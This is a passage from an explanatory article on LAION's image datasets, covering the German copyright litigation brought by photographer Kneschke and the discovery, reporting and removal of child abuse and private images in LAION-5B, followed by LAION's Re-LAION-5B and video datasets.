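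The appeal court asked what technology was widely available when LAION made the copy, and Kneschke had not shown that programs in 2021 could reliably interpret such a clause. He also argued that a programmer could easily have written a tool to find it, but he raised this too late for the judges to consider. Language models can now easily interpret terms of use, so the same clause might well bar a company from downloading the picture in 2026. It would not bar a non-profit research organization, because section 60d has no opt-out.

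Both courts also had to check that the exceptions do not interfere with the normal sale of works or unreasonably harm their owners. Kneschke warned that AI trained on such datasets would compete with photographers. The Regional Court answered that the results of data mining could always help to train a competitor, so his argument would forbid data mining altogether. The appeal court found that analysing the preview did not compete with licences for the photograph, and added that owners can protect themselves by opting out. But the same court had just held Kneschke's opt-out invalid, and he had no right to opt out of data mining for research.

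LAION also does not owe him money. heise's *AI Training* quotes the appeal judges as calling this "the result of the legislative decision" to exempt such uses from payment. (heise's *Laion versus stock photographer* discloses that the lawyer whose firm represents LAION is also heise's own legal counsel.) The judges were applying existing law, and artists who think it unfair will have to persuade legislators to change it.

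### From collecting pictures to training on them

The Regional Court distinguished between compiling a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make new pictures, and ruled only on the first. Lawyers disagree about how much further the appeal ruling goes. Bird & Bird reads it as extending the mining exception to the training of generative AI, and reports that the judges cited the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations of rights. *AI and Copyright* (2025), from the law firm Grünecker, maintains that the ruling concerns only datasets. The Federal Court's summary fits Grünecker's reading better. It already counts comparing a picture with its caption as data mining, so it makes no difference whether later training counts too.

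The AI Act does help with Schuhmann's concession about what lawmakers foresaw. Whatever lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the exception in 2019, they assumed in 2024 that it applies to AI developers. The Regional Court made this argument and added that, since 2019, the performance of trained networks had changed more than the methods of collecting their training data.

The separation protects LAION but not its commercial users. A company that follows the links makes its own copies and can't rely on the research exception. In the EU, it therefore has to respect any reservation of rights. LAION's table doesn't record these reservations, so the company would have to check each website itself.

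Gil Elbaz, the founder of Common Crawl, defended training in the Bloomberg feature by comparing it to an artist who visits museums for inspiration. He doubted that anyone could draw "a straight line" from the training data to what a model produces, but this is sometimes possible. In the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court found that simple prompts could reveal whether a model had memorized a text, and that memorized texts count as copies (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The High Court in London decided Getty's case the other way on this point because Stability AI's model did not store the pictures, as Brechtel explains in *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. The two outcomes are compatible if some models retain recognizable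 works and others do not. The museum comparison would then hold for only some models.

An adviser to the EU's highest court has since taken a position close to LAION's. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over the Gemini chatbot, Szpunar treats training as involving copying of the works used. He concludes, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), that training mostly remains legal, although the chatbot's answers can infringe publishers' rights. Such opinions do not bind the judges. Szpunar also considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. If the judges agree, they can leave those questions unanswered.

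### The appeal in Karlsruhe

Kneschke took his case to the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not what anyone later did with it.

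Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. Section 44b favours LAION, since it defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works. Kneschke probably has a better chance on the agency's ban, on which the two Hamburg courts disagreed.

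German copyright law implements an EU directive, and Koch explained that his court must refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Six days later, in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) described the German judges as poised to refer questions about data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. The European Commission is reviewing whether the rules need reform.

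The court had set no date for its decision when the hearing ended, but Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the date as 17 December 2026. The court may refer its questions to the EU's Court of Justice that day and rule on Kneschke's claim only after that court answers. A lawyer spoke for LAION at the hearing. Schuhmann's statements on copyright to Bloomberg and MLcon appeared in 2023, before any court had ruled on the photograph.

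## Harmful and private images: what he said before and after abuse material was found

No copyright exception covers images that are illegal to possess, and billions of links collected from the open web were likely to include some. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that LAION's data contained millions of images of pornography, violence, child nudity, racist memes and other troubling material. In the Gulf News reprint, Schuhmann said he knew of no child nudity in the dataset, but acknowledged he had not reviewed the data in great depth. He promised to remove such links immediately if told of any. He had also consulted lawyers and run an automated tool to filter out illegal content.

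LAION deliberately left violent images in its data. "We could have filtered out violence from the data we released," Schuhmann said, but keeping it would help people develop software that detects violence. Such software needs violent images to learn from, but LAION could have put them in a separate collection for people building detectors, instead of in the list that image generators learn from. The same article notes that Stable Diffusion easily produced fake photographs of Islamic State beheadings.

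Image sets collected for detection software can also contain illegal images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found several abuse images in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors.

Schuhmann told MLcon that LAION-5B contained "some questionable images" that the volunteers had been unable to filter. He called it a research dataset and said users should examine and filter it thoroughly before using it in a product. He also argued that an open index helps anyone, not only artists, find pictures of themselves and have them taken down. It also, he said, gives security researchers an early start on a technology that was "coming one way or another".

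### What automatic filters leave behind

Some supporters of open AI disagreed with releasing first and filtering later. Yacine Jernite, who leads a team on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that a model is "a very direct reflection of what it's trained on". Jernite also said that users always find ways around restrictions that developers add afterwards. Google took a similar view of its own image generator, Imagen. Its developers audited LAION-400M, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and decided not to release Imagen.

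Abeba Birhane, who criticized LAION for not asking people's consent, had also studied what its data contained. In 2021, before LAION-5B existed, she and two co-authors reported pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M. Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared the captions in LAION-400M with the roughly 2 billion captions in the English part of LAION-5B. They used a language program to estimate how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive, or aimed at a particular person or group, then calculated a "hate content rate", the share of captions that scored above a chosen cut-off.

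The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger dataset in relative terms, so a rate of 1 percent would become about 1.12 percent. The larger dataset also has more than five times as many captions, so the number of hateful ones grew roughly sixfold. The team then used photographs of faces to test models trained on each dataset, and the model trained on the larger one showed more racial bias. Two datasets are too few to prove that size itself was the cause, since people who build larger collections often relax their filters too.

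LAION's safety tags are based only on the image, and Birhane found that traces of hateful text remained in the captions even after strict filtering by those tags. A company that relied on the tags to follow Schuhmann's advice to filter before use would still have trained its model on some hateful captions.

### How Stanford found abuse images without looking at them

In 2023 the AI researcher Alex Champandard found an entry in LAION-5B with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. He alerted David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies harmful uses of technology. Thiel began a systematic search in September.

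American law forbids most researchers to view child sexual abuse images, even to identify them. Child-protection organizations therefore keep lists of digital fingerprints, short codes that software computes from known abuse images. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) selected the entries most likely to be a problem, partly using LAION's own safety tags. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such material, then checked the matches where they could. Thiel used the confirmed cases to look for related entries.

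According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. The confirmed items are about one in 5.8 million entries in the full dataset, but each records a crime against a child. Some victims appeared repeatedly, which makes a model more likely to produce pictures that resemble them.

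Thiel thought his count was too low. In Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview published by Tech Policy Press, he said about 30 percent of the links he checked were already dead. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

Press coverage sometimes went further than the evidence. The headline of an Associated Press report by O'Brien and Hadero (2023), *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, describes suspected items as illegal and treats the whole dataset as training material, although the makers of Stable Diffusion used only parts of it. Thiel was more careful about the effect on models. He thought they could produce abuse imagery mainly by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, and that the real abuse images probably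 also had some influence.

If he is right, deleting the illegal links would not have made the models safe. Thiel therefore recommended that people who had built training sets from LAION-5B delete them or have specialists clean them. He also recommended that websites, where feasible, stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version, unless the models had safety measures, and that anyone building a new dataset check it against the lists of known abuse images.

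He gave LAION credit for trying, but told Hendrix that it had relied on its own keywords, some of which made little sense, when a child-safety organization could have helped it remove every known abuse image during data collection. He told the Associated Press that such a collection should have stayed within a research operation, "if anything". LAION had labelled the dataset as research material, but the label didn't restrict who could download it.

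### What LAION knew before December 2023

404 Media reported that LAION's "leadership" had known since 2021 that abuse material might get into its datasets. The chat message it quotes is by Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, not Schuhmann. A researcher had asked on Discord how LAION handled illegal data. Vencu replied that distributing a link to such an image could probably count as illegal, and that the volunteers had tried to remove these links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

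LAION had kept little of the message's content secret. Schuhmann's public announcement of LAION-400M in August 2021 described filters against abuse material, so he knew of the risk from the start.

LAION's handling of complaints is more troubling. In August 2022, someone reported a dataset entry on Hugging Face, which hosted LAION-5B, because its text related to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway. Champandard blamed "Hugging Face or LAION" for the seven-month delay, so the fault may not have been LAION's alone. But a month after that reply, Schuhmann told Bloomberg he would remove reported links immediately. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

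Before the Stanford study appeared, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time searching for abuse material without finding any. Schuhmann may well have been honest when he said he knew of no child nudity. But his answer gave little assurance, because volunteers cannot lawfully search for abuse images. A promise to remove links on request has the same weakness, since someone must first come across the image and be willing to report it.

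LAION already had part of a better method. It later said it had computed fingerprints of LAION-5B's images in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind the links. It could have asked child-protection organizations then to help compare those fingerprints with their lists, but it made the comparison only in 2024. It is not known whether the organizations would have given a volunteer group access earlier.

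### The withdrawal

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. In its unsigned statement *Safety Review for LAION 5B*, LAION (2023) stated "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and repeated that its datasets "offer only links". It invited the Stanford researchers to join its community and improve the filters. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse data.

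The point about links is a better defense for LAION than for users who downloaded the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set without extraordinary precautions "absolutely" had abuse material.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg, only a day before publication. At the time, it said it had received a copy from Stanford, according to the news site KTVZ. Both statements can be true if the copy came after Bloomberg's call, and Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the release. The complaint is reasonable, since an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner. But Thiel had reported the addresses to child-protection organizations so that they could have the images taken down.

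It was hard to say who was responsible for the images. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told the Associated Press that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan what it took. LAION had told its users to filter the data before building products. Stability AI said that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each had a point, but none of them had stopped the images from being passed on.

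All five of Schuhmann's known interviews took place before the Stanford study. LAION's statements are the association's and may not match what he would say himself.

### Re-LAION-5B

On 30 August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes LAION's work with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, Thiel's group at Stanford, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets abuse images taken off the web. The partners supplied fingerprints, which LAION compared with its own without opening any suspicious links.

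| Source of the fingerprints | Number supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 Stanford had confirmed. It calls the total an upper bound and argues that most of the other links were probably dead, since Stanford had found only 1,008 live ones. That argument is weak because Stanford had examined only half a percent of the dataset. The total is also an upper bound only on material the partners already knew about.

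In the table, the two child-protection organizations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's fingerprints. Some of those may have been suspected images that nobody confirmed. Still, a laboratory that follows LAION's advice to use the organizations' lists could miss a good deal of abuse material if its own data hasn't had a study like Stanford's.

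Thiel had worried that if LAION deleted only the illegal links, anyone could find them by comparing the old and new versions. To prevent this, LAION removed about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from a stricter version that also leaves out most pornography, so the illegal links are hidden among millions of others. People who still had the old dataset could use the new one to clean their copies.

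LAION also admitted that even the best current filters "alone are not reliable enough" to keep abuse material out. In April 2023, Schuhmann had cited an automated filter as his main precaution. Researchers who want the new dataset must now give their affiliation and agree to use it for research. LAION strongly advises against industrial use but chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

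### Photographs of children

Fingerprint lists don't help with pictures that are legal but private. During the clean-up, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent 399 links to LAION in two batches. The linked pictures might reveal private information about children, but none contained abuse material. LAION said it could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed every link that matched her list.

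This case partly supports Schuhmann's argument that an open index lets people find private pictures. Human Rights Watch could search LAION-5B, whereas outsiders cannot search a company's secret training data. But it took a human rights organization to find these photographs, and few families would think to look for their children in an AI dataset. Removing a link from the dataset also does not remove the picture from the original website.

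Consent is a worse problem for intimate pictures that somebody else published without permission. Thiel found many of these in the dataset and told Hendrix that most of the people in them probably never wanted the images distributed.

### An audit that came after the downloads

Thiel gave the strongest support for Schuhmann's transparency argument. He told Hendrix that he could do the study only because LAION had published its data. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted their makers to let auditors examine their training data. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it did not use LAION's data, but outsiders could not check the data it did use.

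But the audit came late, when LAION-5B had been public for almost 21 months. Open-source programmers can rely on strangers to find mistakes, but most people can't legally search for abuse images. Thiel needed a fingerprint service and a partner with legal permission to look. LAION could have asked such organizations to check the dataset before publishing it, and other researchers would still have had an open dataset to study.

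Nobody could recall existing copies of the dataset. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw because no central authority hosts the data. The models trained on them are a bigger problem. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and said such models appeared to be behind at least five recent cases of fake explicit images of schoolchildren. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the Associated Press about the early version of Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway eventually removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face.

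Thiel wanted more openness about training data and much better checks before release. He acknowledged that a company can more easily restrict a model that runs on the company's own machines, but he did not conclude that open models should disappear.

### The Big Video Dataset

LAION's next very large collection shows how far its practice has changed. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), including Schuhmann, report downloading 80 million of the videos they had listed, a total of 13.5 million hours. About 97 percent came from YouTube and the rest from Vimeo and Dailymotion.

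Access to the videos is stricter than it was for LAION-5B. Only research institutions can download them, after accepting terms of use, so LAION should have a better idea of who holds a copy if someone finds an illegal video. The project page by Hochlehnert and colleagues also rules out commercial use. The list of addresses and the captioned parts of the dataset are on Hugging Face. But LAION can no longer say that it offers only links, because it now supplies the videos themselves.

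The checks at the point of collection are weaker. Hochlehnert and colleagues applied no additional safety filters at that stage, reasoning that the three platforms already moderate harmful content. Moderated platforms are probably safer sources than the web as a whole, but much of what Thiel found in LAION-5B had come from large, moderated platforms. As a likely reason, he told Hendrix that many platforms check files at upload, so they can miss files that are older than the check or that child-protection organizations identify only later. The same gap could affect the new dataset, whose videos span almost two decades.

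The videos also raise privacy concerns. The largest category, with 22 percent of the videos, is YouTube's "People & Blogs", a likely place for recordings of ordinary people and their families. If one of them deletes a video from YouTube, the copies that research institutions have already downloaded remain until someone deletes those too.
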